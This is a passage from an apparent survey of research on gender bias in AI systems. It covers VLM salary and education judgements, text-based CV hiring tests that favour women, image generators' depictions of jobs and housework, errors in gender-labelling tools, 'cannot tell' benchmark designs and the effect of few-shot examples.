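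The multiple-choice prompt didn't mention stereotypes, and the gender differences were much less certain. Chen and colleagues checked whether the average gap would persist with a different selection of source photographs. The gap between men and women was clearly different from zero in only one of the eight combinations of model and question. GPT-5 tended to pick the man as better educated when comparing two people, but assigned women slightly higher education levels when it saw one person at a time. The format and the instructions both changed, so either could have caused the reversal.

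Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's multiple-choice answers on FOCUS with its answers on VisBias, an earlier test that uses ordinary photographs. On VisBias, each gender's answers departed roughly two to eight times as far from the overall distribution as on FOCUS. The two sets contain different people, so this isn't a direct measure of the effect of clothing and background, but it suggests that tests with uncontrolled photographs can overstate the effect of gender itself.

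### Recommended salaries by occupation

The salary task is the closest of the three to a real hiring decision, because the model has relevant information about the candidate. For each occupation, Chen and colleagues combined 50 biographies with all 80 portraits, for 4,000 cases. They removed names and gendered pronouns from the biographies, so the only cue to gender was the portrait. The table shows the p-value for gender, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if gender had no effect. It doesn't show which gender got higher salaries or how large the difference was.

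| Occupation | Llama 3.2 90B | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 0.121 | 0.251 | 0.075 |
| Cook | 0.001 | 0.698 | 0.007 |
| Doctor | 0.625 | 0.163 | 0.286 |
| Lawyer | 0.137 | 0.219 | 0.013 |
| Nurse | 0.143 | 0.661 | 0.988 |
| Teacher | 0.355 | 0.601 | 0.123 |
| All six | 0.133 | 0.349 | 0.082 |

Three of the 18 results for individual occupations have p-values below 0.05, while chance alone would produce about one. After a strict correction for the number of tests, only Llama's result for cooks remains significant. Cooks are also the only occupation for which two models showed an effect before the correction. GPT-5 showed no significant effect of gender for any job. Chen and colleagues note that gender gaps in this task were usually smaller than racial ones, that their direction varied, and that a few extreme salaries could strongly affect the averages.

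GPT-5's results therefore range from a strong preference for men as higher earners to no detectable effect on salary recommendations. Similarly, Abdullah X found that text models linked surnames with social class but hardly used them when scoring applicants. In both studies, the effect was strong when the model had to choose with almost no other information, and weak or absent when it had relevant information. The results for Llama and Gemini show that a biography doesn't always remove the effect.

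In a smaller extension of the multiple-choice test, Chen and colleagues added software developers, using four source photographs. On average, Gemini put men in slightly lower salary brackets than women, and GPT-5 put them in slightly higher ones. Qwen favoured men by about six times as much as GPT-5 did. So few photographs provide only weak evidence, but there is no sign of a common bias towards men across the three models, even in an occupation strongly associated with men.

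A small trial also included androgynous faces, with 36 images of each kind. For education, the models' answers about androgynous people were almost identical to those about women. For salary, the difference between men and androgynous people was clearer than the one between men and women. This suggests that comparing only men and women can miss a disadvantage for people whose appearance fits neither category.

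### Text-only hiring tests favour women

Tests without pictures can give the opposite result. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 language models to choose the better of two candidates for a job. One CV had a man's name and the other a woman's. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again. With ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions, this produced 30,690 usable decisions.

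The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, a selection gap of about 14 percentage points in favour of women. The preference was significant in every model. Women were chosen more often in every profession, though the difference was not significant for carpenters. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender increased the share to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and gave each label equally often to the CVs of men and women, the preference disappeared.

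The order of the CVs mattered more than gender. Models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. Since women and men came first equally often, the two averages are enough to work out how often the woman won in each position:

| Position of the woman's CV | Woman chosen | Man chosen |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 30% |
| Second | 43% | 57% |

So despite the overall preference for women, a man listed first usually beat a woman listed second. Swapping the names prevents the order effect from creating a false gender gap, but the effect can still hide a real one. For example, a model that always chose the first CV would select exactly 50% women, whatever it associated with the names. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding comparisons in which the choice changed with the order.

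When the models rated one CV at a time from 1 to 10, women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than men, and the difference wasn't significant in any individual model. A forced choice between two almost identical CVs can turn a tiny preference into a clear difference in selection rates, because little else distinguishes the candidates.

Newer text models show a similar preference. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 60 CVs in a standard Japanese format. Each CV appeared with 12 women's names and 12 men's names. The CVs scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale with women's names than with men's, and the difference was significant in four of the five models. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the difference.

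### Why the two sets of results can both be right

A model can favour women overall and still follow occupational stereotypes. Suppose it chooses the woman 52% of the time for carpentry and 62% of the time for nursing. It favours women for both jobs, but the difference between them matches the stereotype. Rozado found a similar pattern, in which models tended to choose the woman more often for professions with a higher share of women (a correlation of 0.48). Guesses about hidden people also combine a default with a stereotype, but here the default favours women.

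Hoffstedde and colleagues' results fit the stereotype less well. The preference for women was strongest for secretaries but weakest for nurses, and it was slightly stronger in finance than in healthcare. Their test covered only four roles, so it is weak evidence about occupations in general.

The tasks also differ. In PAIRS and GenderBias-VL, models have to say what job a person has, so they may use gender as a clue when the picture is ambiguous. Rozado's models were told which job both candidates had applied for and had to choose the better qualified one. A model could label a woman in scrubs a nurse and still choose her for a post as a doctor when given her CV. The 22 models in the image-based study showed both patterns. They gave women more credit for skills, but their judgements about occupations followed the labour market.

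The source of the preference for women is unknown. Hoffstedde and colleagues mention a proposed explanation that training on human feedback overcorrects for older patterns in the data that favoured men. Rozado leaves open whether the preference comes from the original training text or from later training. Neither study used portraits, so they can't show whether a face would have the same effect as a name. Chen and colleagues' salary task is the closest comparison, and its small, inconsistent gender effects resemble Rozado's results for single CVs more than those for pairs.

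### From paid jobs to housework and newer models

These studies offer only indirect evidence about whom a model would choose to cook dinner or clean the house. PAIRS includes matched pictures of men and women in everyday situations such as cooking and pushing a pram, but Fraser and Kiritchenko used them to compare Black and white people, with questions about wealth, education and status, and didn't report a gender comparison. The other image tests use paid jobs, including "housekeeper", which normally means someone employed by a household or hotel.

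Results for jobs can't be assumed to hold for tasks, because the stereotype may change direction. If models' preferences matched who does the work, they would favour men as professional chefs and women as home cooks. The 22 open models leaned towards women for "cook", which is compatible with a stereotype about home cooking. But they leaned towards men for "cleaner" and had no consistent preference for "housekeeper", so it would be wrong to assume that they assign all domestic work to women. The evidence on programming is more consistent, since these models judged men a better fit for "developer".

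Being good at a task is also different from being responsible for it. Someone might think that men and women cook equally well but still expect a woman to do the cooking. Asking who should make dinner could reveal that expectation, which a question about skill would miss. A suitable test would ask this about matched pictures of a couple at home, with no information about their jobs or abilities.

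The best image-based evidence here on leading commercial models comes from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025 and since replaced by newer versions. Both could reproduce a stereotype about earnings when asked to, but when a biography was available, GPT-5 showed no reliable effect of gender on salary and Gemini showed one for only two of six jobs. The larger and more consistent gaps in suitability come from open models released in 2024 or earlier, so the size of those gaps is a poor guide to how current leading models would behave. The stronger open models often had larger gaps, so greater capability alone is no reason to expect the gaps to have disappeared.

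## Choosing whom to draw for an activity

A request for "a person baking bread" doesn't specify the person's gender, but the resulting picture usually shows a man or a woman. A VLM describing a photograph can write "person", but an image generator can avoid choosing a gender only by hiding the baker, for example by showing only hands.

Stable Diffusion, Flux and similar image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture that fits the prompt. Different noise gives a different picture, so the same prompt can produce a woman one time and a man the next. A single picture is therefore no evidence of bias, and researchers have to generate many and count the women and men.

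### Everyday activities, places and objects

Most studies of image generators use jobs. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, wrote 3,217 prompts, most of them about other parts of life:

| Group | Prompts | Where the list came from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | 1,405 | US crowdworkers describing things they had recently done | "a person who is cleaning the house" |
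| Contexts (places) | 737 | A database of scenes | "a person at the hospital" |
| Objects | 500 | Common physical objects in a dictionary database | "a person and a pillow" |
| Occupations | 575 | The Bureau of Labor Statistics | "a person working as a carpet installer" |

A language model fixed the grammar. Each prompt had five versions, which began with "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague". Five open generators (three from the Stable Diffusion family and two from the Flux family) each drew 40 pictures per version, or 200 per prompt. Together they drew 3,217,000 pictures.

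To label gender, the researchers used one program to find the people in each picture, cropped around each person, and had the generative VLM InternVL2-8B choose between "female", "male" and "unclear". Cropping removed most of the background, so a kitchen had less chance of swaying the label. They discarded pictures with no recognisable man or woman and pictures that contained both. They also dropped a prompt for any generator with fewer than 100 usable pictures. This left 2,293,295 pictures, from which they calculated the share of women for each prompt:

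share of women = pictures of women / (pictures of women + pictures of men)

They then grouped similar activities and averaged the shares. These are some of the most one-sided groups:

| Mostly women | Share of women | Mostly men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby care | 88% | Football | 2% |
| Crafting, such as crocheting | 85% | Mowing the lawn | 3% |
| Shopping | 83% | Car maintenance | 8% |
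| Yoga and similar exercise | 83% | Computer gaming | 9% |
| Volunteering | 82% | Watching films | 10% |
| Baking | 76% | Yard work | 16% |

Housework was less strongly associated with women than baking was. Women made up 68% of the people doing laundry, 66% of those washing dishes and 56% of those vacuuming or doing similar cleaning, but only 5% of those doing work outside the house. Unlike in most indoor chores, women were a minority in paid work, making up 34% of the people in the "regular work" group and 24% in a group about money, although they made up 63% in teaching.

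In the contexts, where the prompt gives a place but no activity, most places produced mostly men, including car-related places (7% women) and industrial workplaces (9%). Schools (68%) and places for childcare (60%) were among the few exceptions. Objects gave more even results, with many near 40% women, but jewellery reached 77%, while musical instruments were at 27% and metal objects at 21%. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) similarly found that a generator drew mostly men for a person playing music, while reading and words such as "pink" and "child" shifted the results towards women.

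Occupations were the most polarised group, ranging from 1% women in construction jobs to 96% in nursing jobs. A study that uses only job titles such as "chef" can therefore make a generator look more one-sided than it is for everyday activities such as "a person cooking in the kitchen".

The labels are probably reliable for clear figures. InternVL2-8B matched the human label on 228 of VISOGENDER's 229 single-person photographs. But those were real photographs, and a crop can still include an apron or a tool belt. Such clothing could have decided the label for an unclear figure, because InternVL2 models showed some of the strongest links between gender and occupation when asked who suited a job. The "unclear" option removed 302,829 pictures, which limited this problem.

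### Jobs in 13 commercial generators

The generators in that study were all open models. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, by Juan Manuel Contreras, tested commercial ones in July and August 2025. Contreras works at Aymara, which makes the software that wrote the prompts and scored the pictures. There were 25 prompts each for male-typed jobs, female-typed jobs and jobs with no strong stereotype. Each generator was given every prompt once, and two Amazon models refused a total of ten requests, which left 965 pictures.

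Men appeared in 61.0% of the pictures overall, in 93.0% of those for male-typed jobs and in 22.5% of those for female-typed jobs. The generators differed considerably, as these five show:

| Generator | Men in male-typed jobs | Men in female-typed jobs | Men in other jobs | Men overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen-4 | 96% | 4% | 40% | 46.7% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 64% | 37.5% | 44% | 48.6% |
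| Google Imagen 4 | 96% | 16% | 44% | 52.0% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 96% | 16% | 88% | 66.7% |
| Recraft V3 | 100% | 24% | 96% | 73.3% |

Gen-4 divided the jobs by gender more sharply than any other generator, but it drew men in nearly half of its pictures overall. It therefore stereotyped the jobs strongly but showed no sign of defaulting to men.

Nova Canvas was the only generator without a statistically significant difference between the two kinds of job. But with about 25 pictures of each kind, the test could easily miss a real difference of 26 points. Contreras takes Nova Canvas's result as a sign that developers can reduce the bias, perhaps by choosing different training data or rewriting users' prompts. The test can't show whether Amazon did either of these.

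A person checked 140 of the scores and agreed with 135. The software scored only whether the picture showed a man, and it was less likely than the human checker to label an unclear figure as one. The true share of men may therefore be slightly higher than 61.0%.

### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

*Newer Is Not Fairer*, by Gupta and Brown, compared four versions of Stable Diffusion to see whether newer ones are less biased. Each version drew 2,000 pictures covering 20 jobs, with five wordings per job and 20 pictures per wording. DeepFace, a face-analysis program, labelled 76.4% of all 8,000 pictures as men. For programmers, the share was between 97% and 100% in every version.

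The averages in the paper are enough to work out approximate shares for the ten male-typed and ten female-typed jobs:

| Version | Men overall | Men in male-typed jobs | Men in female-typed jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 77% | 94% | 60% | 34 points |
| SD 2.1 | 77% | 96% | 59% | 37 points |
| SDXL | 81% | 97% | 66% | 31 points |
| SD 3 Medium | 70% | 95% | 45% | 50 points |

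SDXL drew more men than the versions before it, and SD 3 Medium drew fewer. Gupta and Brown conclude that bias does not fall steadily with each generation. The table suggests that SD 3 Medium defaulted to men less but separated the jobs more by gender, because nearly all the additional women appeared in female-typed jobs. The greater separation brought it closer to the US workforce, where the difference between these two sets of jobs is about 61 points.

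The gender labels make these figures less certain, especially for female-typed jobs. DeepFace labelled 40% of SDXL's nurses as men, but *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) found that 99% were women. It used GPT-5-mini, whose labels agreed well with those of three human annotators. Different prompts are unlikely to explain the disagreement, because *ContextBias* also placed people in settings unrelated to their jobs and this hardly changed the gender of the nurses. Mechanics likewise remained 94% to 100% male across the four generators tested.

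If 99% of the nurses were really women, DeepFace must have mistaken about four in ten of them for men. This is possible, since *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) found that DeepFace correctly labelled only 68.7% of the "happy" women drawn by SD 2.1 and 11.3% of the "unhappy" ones. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that one author checked 50 labels and agreed with 48. If DeepFace had misread four in ten women in every job, there would probably have been about eight disagreements, so the errors may be concentrated in certain jobs or versions. Part of the apparent improvement in SD 3 Medium could then come from its women being easier for DeepFace to recognise. The result for programmers is much less sensitive to such errors, because even if DeepFace misread four in ten women there, correcting for it would raise the share of women to only about 5%.

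### How labelling errors change the counts

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, measured such errors directly. Two people labelled 6,000 pictures from three generators, and the researchers compared these labels with those of seven automatic methods. Every method was less accurate for women than for men. The last column below shows the share of women each method would report for a generator that drew equal numbers of clear pictures of men and women.

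| Method | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Reported share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97% | 90% | 46% |
| FairFace | 99% | 88% | 45% |
| MiVOLO | 99% | 81% | 41% |
| Face++ | 98% | 77% | 39% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 96% | 37% | 20% |

Errors like these create an apparent default to men. They can't explain the whole male skew, since human annotators also labelled 64% of the pictures as men and 24% as women. The annotators couldn't assign a gender to the remaining 12%, for example because the picture showed several people or no face. Standard CLIP assigned a gender to all of those pictures.

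Discarding doubtful pictures can also distort the result. The CLIP-Prob method kept a picture only if CLIP's confidence score for the gender was at least 90%. It discarded about 81% of the clear pictures and overstated one generator's bias by 27%. The small number of pictures left for each prompt may be part of the reason. Lyu and colleagues scored each prompt by the absolute difference between the numbers of men and women, divided by their total. A generator that drew men or women at random with equal probability would score about 0.18 on average with 20 pictures per prompt, but about 0.38 with four.

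Some automatic methods identify gender very accurately when faces are clear. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three on generated images of groups in which everyone was supposed to have the same gender. FairFace and CLIP were more than 99% accurate, compared with 92.7% for DeepFace.

### Asking for two people at once

An image generator can look fairly balanced when it draws one person but follow gender stereotypes when it draws two. Wan and Chang (2024) showed this for OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, using their Paired Stereotype Test. They paired each of 20 male-typed jobs with each of 20 female-typed jobs, in both orders, which gave 800 prompts such as "one CEO on the left and one assistant on the right". For comparison, DALL-E 3 also drew each job alone three times. Human annotators labelled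 the people in the images as masculine or feminine.

The stereotype score is the percentage of people whose gender matches the stereotype minus the percentage whose gender doesn't. A score of 100 means everyone matches, and 0 means an even split.

| Jobs | Score, one person | Score, two people | Women, one person | Women, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male-typed | −30.0 | 49.7 | 65% | 25% |
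| Female-typed | 50.0 | 45.0 | 75% | 72.5% |

In single portraits, DALL-E 3 drew mostly women for both male-typed and female-typed jobs. When it drew two people, the share of women in male-typed jobs fell by 40 percentage points, while the share in female-typed jobs hardly changed. Developers, for example, were women in two of three single portraits but only 8 of 40 paired ones. Cooks, which the test counts as male-typed, were women in two of three single portraits and 15 of 40 paired ones. Bakers, which it counts as female-typed, were women in all three single portraits and 28 of 40 paired ones.

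Wan and Chang attribute the increase to the contrast between the two roles, which makes it easy for the model to follow both stereotypes at once. If every picture had shown one man and one woman, the two scores would have been equal, because a man in the male-typed job would always appear with a woman in the female-typed one. The scores are nearly equal, at 49.7 and 45.0, so DALL-E 3 may usually have drawn a mixed pair. It would then have had to assign one job to each gender, and even a modest association could determine which. Similarly, when text models chose between two almost identical CVs, a tiny preference became a clear gap. Another possibility is that OpenAI's measures for making single portraits more diverse worked less well for pairs.

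The test always combined a male-typed job with a female-typed one, so it can't show whether the contrast matters or whether any second person would have the same effect. Requests for two CEOs or two assistants would help to answer that. Wan and Chang found a smaller increase when both people worked in the same field but one had more power, such as an accounting manager and an accounting assistant. The overall score rose from 4.6 for single portraits to 19.0 for pairs.

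The results for single portraits are also less stable than those for pairs. With three pictures per job, the overall score was 20, −5 and 15 in the three rounds. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) found almost the opposite default in DALL-E 3. Only 3.2% of its pictures for gender-balanced jobs showed women, and only 46.8% did even for jobs in which more than 90% of Finnish workers are women. The reason for the disagreement is unknown, but the conflicting results make it unsafe to generalise that DALL-E 3 favours women in single portraits.

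Pairs are also harder to label. BLIP, a VLM that answers questions about pictures, agreed closely with the human annotators on single portraits (0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On pairs, its agreement fell to 0.06, apparently because it couldn't connect the question to the right person, much like the encoders that confused who was repairing a device. FairFace, which finds and labels each face separately, reached 0.89.

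### Where generators exaggerate real-world shares

Contreras compared the commercial generators with US labour data, which four language models had looked up for each job:

| Jobs | Men in the workforce | Men in the pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male-typed | 81.1% | 93.0% | +11.9 points |
| No strong stereotype | 49.8% | 68.3% | +18.5 points |
| Female-typed | 17.0% | 22.5% | +5.5 points |

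The paper describes the result for female-typed jobs as a shortage of men, but its percentages show slightly more men than in the workforce, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the generators overrepresented men in all three groups of jobs. This strengthened the stereotype only for male-typed jobs, and the generators differed most from the workforce in jobs without a strong stereotype. Not every generator followed this pattern. Gen-4, for example, overrepresented men in male-typed jobs and women in female-typed jobs.

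Girrbach and colleagues made the same comparison for 365 occupations. Each of the five generators they tested increased the men's majority in 79% to 88% of the occupations with more men, but increased the women's majority in only 41% to 63% of those with more women. Other generators also lean towards men. Midjourney drew a woman for just 11 of the 67 occupations in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026). In *The Digital Mirror*, however, Ideogram stayed close to Finnish workforce shares for every group of jobs.

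Girrbach and colleagues suspect that generators exaggerate imbalances in everyday activities too, but had no statistics to test this. American time-use figures suggest otherwise for some housework. Women account for about 72% of the time spent on kitchen cleanup and 73% of the time spent on housework such as cleaning and laundry. The generators drew women in 66% of the pictures of dishwashing, 68% of those of laundry and 56% of those of vacuuming and cleaning. The categories don't match exactly, and the training pictures come from more than one country. Still, the generated pictures appear to understate how unequally Americans divide this work, even though they don't show women and men equally often.

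## How the wording of the activity and the question changes the result

Women do most of the cooking in American homes, but men hold most of the paid jobs as chefs, so the gender a model links with cooking may depend on whether the prompt describes cooking at home or as a job. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* included prompts for both kinds of cooking and for several computing jobs. Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Cascade, Meta's Emu and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 each generated 50 pictures per prompt, and the researchers labelled the gender of the people by hand. The table shows the share of the majority gender.

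| Prompt | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Cascade | Emu | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person cooking in the kitchen | 68% or more | 54% | 60% | 63% |
| A chef | 68% or more | 68% or more | 68% or more | 68% or more |
| An AI researcher | 64% | 68% or more | 68% or more | 65% |
| A computer engineer | 68% or more | 68% or more | 56% | 66% |
| A data scientist | 68% or more | 68% or more | 68% or more | 68% or more |

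These shares are calculated from the study's p-values, which fit a test on 100 pictures, probably because the researchers entered percentages as if they were counts. For DALL-E 3's pictures of AI researchers, the method gives 65% women, which matches the share reported in the text.

The two Stable Diffusion models and Emu drew more women for the kitchen prompt and more men for "a chef". With only 50 pictures, a generator that draws women and men equally often could easily produce a 54% or 60% share of women, so only Stable Diffusion XL clearly drew more women in the kitchen. The change between the kitchen and chef prompts is much more certain, and it matches how Americans divide this work. All three models also drew mostly men for jobs that require higher education, which probably include the computing jobs.

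DALL-E 3 drew more women for 28 of the 30 prompts in the study. This is probably due in large part to OpenAI's software, which rewrites each prompt before the generator receives it. For example, it expanded "A Doctor" into a long description of a South Asian woman in a clinic. It rewrote the prompt even when asked not to. Comparing two wordings in DALL-E 3 therefore partly means comparing two rewritten prompts that the user never sees.

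### Asking who cooks and asking for a script about a cook

Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, found an even sharper reversal for the word "cook". They tested eight language models on 12 occupations and 10 domestic activities in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The tests used text alone, so the result is only indirect evidence about VLMs.

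In the direct version, the models said who typically does each activity in a given country. Another model converted the answers to a scale:

- −2: almost always men
- −1: most often men
- 0: men and women equally
- +1: most often women
- +2: almost always women

In the other version, the models wrote material such as a film or podcast script about a person in the same role. The researchers scored a script +2 if the protagonist was female, −2 if male, and 0 if it had no individual protagonist with a clear gender.

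For "cook", the average was +1.16 when the models answered directly, slightly beyond "most often women", but −0.94 in the scripts. Each man counts as −2 and each woman as +2, so −0.94 means the share of male protagonists was 47 percentage points higher than the share of female ones. If every script had a protagonist of clear gender, about 73% of the cooks would be men.

The difference between home and professional cooking may again explain part of this reversal. The direct prompt was a question about who "typically does the following", followed by the word "Cook", which a model could interpret as the household chore. The script prompt presented cooking as an occupation. Kazemi and colleagues classify "cook" as a role that covers both restaurant work and cooking at home. They also report that the Yoruba translation confused "cook" with "police officer", which could distort the answers in that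 language.

Ambiguity can't explain the whole shift, though, because the scores for clearly domestic activities also moved towards men:

| Role | Direct answer | Scripts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for elderly relatives | +1.58 | +0.28 | −1.31 |
| Grocery shopping | +1.57 | −0.01 | −1.58 |
| Playing with children | +1.31 | −0.52 | −1.83 |
| Cook | +1.16 | −0.94 | −2.10 |
| Secretary | +0.94 | +0.51 | −0.43 |
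| Engineer | −1.27 | −1.05 | +0.22 |
| Legislator | −1.44 | −0.66 | +0.78 |

Engineers and legislators moved slightly towards women in the scripts, so the shift towards men was not uniform. Across the 22 roles, direct answers ranged from −1.44 to +1.75, while scripts ranged from −1.47 to +0.51. These ranges are consistent with the models defaulting more strongly to men and relying less on each role's stereotype when writing scripts. VLMs showed a similar combination of default and stereotype when guessing the gender of hidden figures.

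The language of the prompt also affected the scores. When models wrote scripts instead of answering directly, their scores were lower by an average of 1.36 in Hindi and 1.27 in Yoruba. When the prompts were in English but asked about people in India or Nigeria, the changes were small and not statistically significant. Hindi's grammatical gender might encourage a male protagonist, but Yoruba has no grammatical gender, so grammar alone can't explain the difference.

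Kazemi and colleagues surveyed 695 people about who does each activity in their country. Adding an instruction to the script prompt, either to balance the genders or not to default to a male protagonist, made almost all the models overrepresent women relative to the survey's averages. GPT-5.1's correlation with the survey answers fell from 0.45 to −0.22 with the first instruction and to −0.09 with the second. Asking for realistic demographics avoided this overrepresentation but didn't reliably improve the match with the survey.

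### What changes when "cannot tell" is an option

Models often give a neutral answer to an open question about a picture but pick a gender when forced to choose, as they did with the pictures of faceless chefs. Multiple-choice tests can avoid forcing a guess by adding an option such as "cannot be determined". Two such tests adapt the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of text questions. Its ambiguous situations don't give enough information to choose between two people.

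*SB-Bench* (Narnaware, Vayani and colleagues, 2025) pairs 7,500 of these questions with photographs from the web. In one example, two people have stayed behind after a party, and the model is asked who was acting calmly and reasonably. The options are the woman, the man and "not enough info". The bias score appears to be the share of questions where a model picks a person instead of the neutral option.

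For gender identity, the score was 5.6% for GPT-4o, 37.9% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 52.0% for InternVL2-8B and 80.4% for Molmo-7B. A model that picked among three options at random would score about 67%. So Molmo's score is evidence that it rarely recognises when information is missing, but is weak evidence of which gender it favours. The gender identity category also includes comparisons involving transgender people.

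*Fairness Failure Modes of Multimodal LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues) scored these two tendencies separately. Its test, MultiBBQ, used generated images to study gender, race, religion and age bias in 28 models. The table shows results for questions with a picture and no written context. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Chose "Unknown" | Chose the stereotyped person | Stereotyped share when naming someone |
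|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 1.0% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 98.0% | 1.2% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.8% | 5.8% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.1% | 10.1% | 67% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29.0% | 43.0% | 61% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 6.0% | 51.6% | 55% |

LLaVA chose the stereotyped person about 50 times as often as GPT-4o, almost entirely because it chose "Unknown" much less often. When the models did name someone, all six moderately favoured the stereotyped person. GPT-4o's 73% comes from very few answers, so it isn't evidence that GPT-4o has the strongest stereotypes. These results also don't show what the models would answer if "Unknown" were removed, because the questions for which they named someone may differ from the rest.

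A model can also choose "Unknown" too often. MultiBBQ included questions whose text gave the answer. In one, a woman was good at science and wanted to study physics, while a man was struggling with maths and wanted to change subject. The model had to say who wanted to leave science and engineering. Across all four kinds of bias, GPT-4o answered only 24.5% of such questions correctly and GPT-5 38.3%, compared with 85.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 97.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

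Chen and colleagues therefore combined the share of correct answers on three types of question: a picture alone (a), a picture with ambiguous text (b), and a picture with text that settles the matter (c). They used the harmonic mean, which a single low value pulls down sharply:

fairness score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

GPT-4o's shares of 98.7%, 99.4% and 24.5% give a score of about 49%, although their ordinary average is 74%. It scored 70% on gender alone, but much worse results on race and religion lowered its overall score. A test made up only of ambiguous questions, like SB-Bench, would not reveal this weakness.

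### Why MultiBBQ writes "the person on the right"

The original BBQ questions identify the two people in the text, for example as a man and a woman. If a picture test kept those words, a model could detect from the text alone that the question called for a choice by gender, and answer "Unknown" without using the picture. MultiBBQ therefore uses "the person on the left" and "the person on the right" in the ambiguous context and the answer options, so that only the picture shows each person's gender. The change also makes it less useful for a model to have the published BBQ questions in its training data.

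SB-Bench removed details that reveal gender from the scene descriptions, but some of its answer options still say "the man" and "the woman", so it is less certain that a neutral answer depended on the photograph.

Whether a question names the groups may greatly affect how often models answer "Unknown". Rezaei and colleagues gave 23 open models text questions that named the two groups, and picture questions that identified people only by their position. Across seven kinds of bias, the average share of "Unknown" answers was 29 percentage points lower with pictures. InternVL3.5-38B's share fell from 91% to 38%, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B's fell only from 95% to 85%. The picture questions both added an image and removed the group names, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Picture questions with "the man" and "the woman" as options would show how much each contributed.

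Chen and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the picture by replacing it with a blank image and keeping the text the same. Most models scored better on fairness with the blank image, which the researchers took as a sign that processing pictures amplifies bias. But a blank image contains nobody, so "Unknown" is an obvious answer to a question about who in the image did something. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how much processing pictures amplifies bias.

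Researchers also have to account for a question's direction (positive or negative). Suppose a model names the woman as the secretary 80% of the time and the man as the board chair 80% of the time. Both answers follow the stereotype, so the correct score is 80%. If a researcher treats "the woman" as the stereotyped answer to both questions, the scores are 80% and 20%, which average to 50%. Rezaei and colleagues found this problem in their own data. The models' stereotype score was 49.6% when the calculation ignored the question's direction and 77.0% when it accounted for direction.

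The order of the options mattered less. In that study, models chose the neutral answer 66.7% of the time when it came last and about 61% when it came first or second. In SB-Bench, Narnaware and colleagues shuffled the options for two models, and the scores varied by about 2 points or less. They also found that the models' written explanations mostly agreed with the options they chose.

### Examples that show only men or only women

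Many users put a few worked examples in a prompt to show a model the kind of answer they want. Xiang and colleagues tested whether the gender of the people in those examples changes the answer to the next question. With their framework, VL-BICLE, they gave six VLMs up to eight example pictures with captions or answers. The people in the examples were all men, all women, an equal mix or a random selection.

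In the pronoun test on VISOGENDER's pictures of one person, MiniCPM-o 2.6's error rate without examples was 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. After eight examples showing only women, it was 27.2 points higher for men, although the test pictures and the question were the same.

The effect came mainly from extra errors on the gender missing from the examples. In pictures of two people, Qwen-VL used the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of the women after eight examples showing only men, compared with 9.7% after eight showing only women. Phi-3.5-vision's error rate for men was 67.5% after female examples, compared with 9.4% after male ones.

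In captions, the shift usually went in the same direction but was much smaller. On MS-COCO photographs, women's error rate differed by at most about 1.5 percentage points between male-only and female-only examples. Qwen3-VL-8B was the exception, with low error rates for both genders whatever the examples showed.

Xiang and colleagues describe the examples as pushing a model's bias towards the gender shown, but copying might explain much of the pronoun result. If all eight examples use "his", the most obvious continuation is "his", whatever the model associates with the job. Copying would also explain why the effect was small in captions, where the gender word is one part of a longer answer.

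Visual question answering showed no such shift. Xiang and colleagues tested three of the models with general questions about pictures, after replacing words such as "man" with neutral ones. Changing the gender in the examples altered the gap between men's and women's error rates by at most 1.8 points. They conclude that the examples affect bias only when the answer contains gendered language. Most of the answers in this test had nothing to do with gender, so there was no pronoun to copy. The result doesn't show what would happen with questions about who suits a job.

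Choosing examples by similarity to the new picture didn't solve the problem. The collection of MS-COCO examples had about twice as many men as women, and two similarity-based methods selected mostly men. For Phi-3.5-vision, both methods left a slightly larger gap against women than using only male examples did. Balancing the collection helped only partly.

Replacing the example photographs helped a little. The researchers used two image generators, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, to draw new pictures from the existing captions, which they left unchanged. Most models then became less likely to mention gender, so the researchers also compared only the models' captions that did mention it. Among those, the gap between men and women shrank in 24 of 32 comparisons, but by more than half a percentage point in only two. The quality of the captions hardly changed. The method takes little effort,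 but the researchers didn't try it on pronouns, where the examples had by far the largest effect.

### The same instrument in words, pictures and sound

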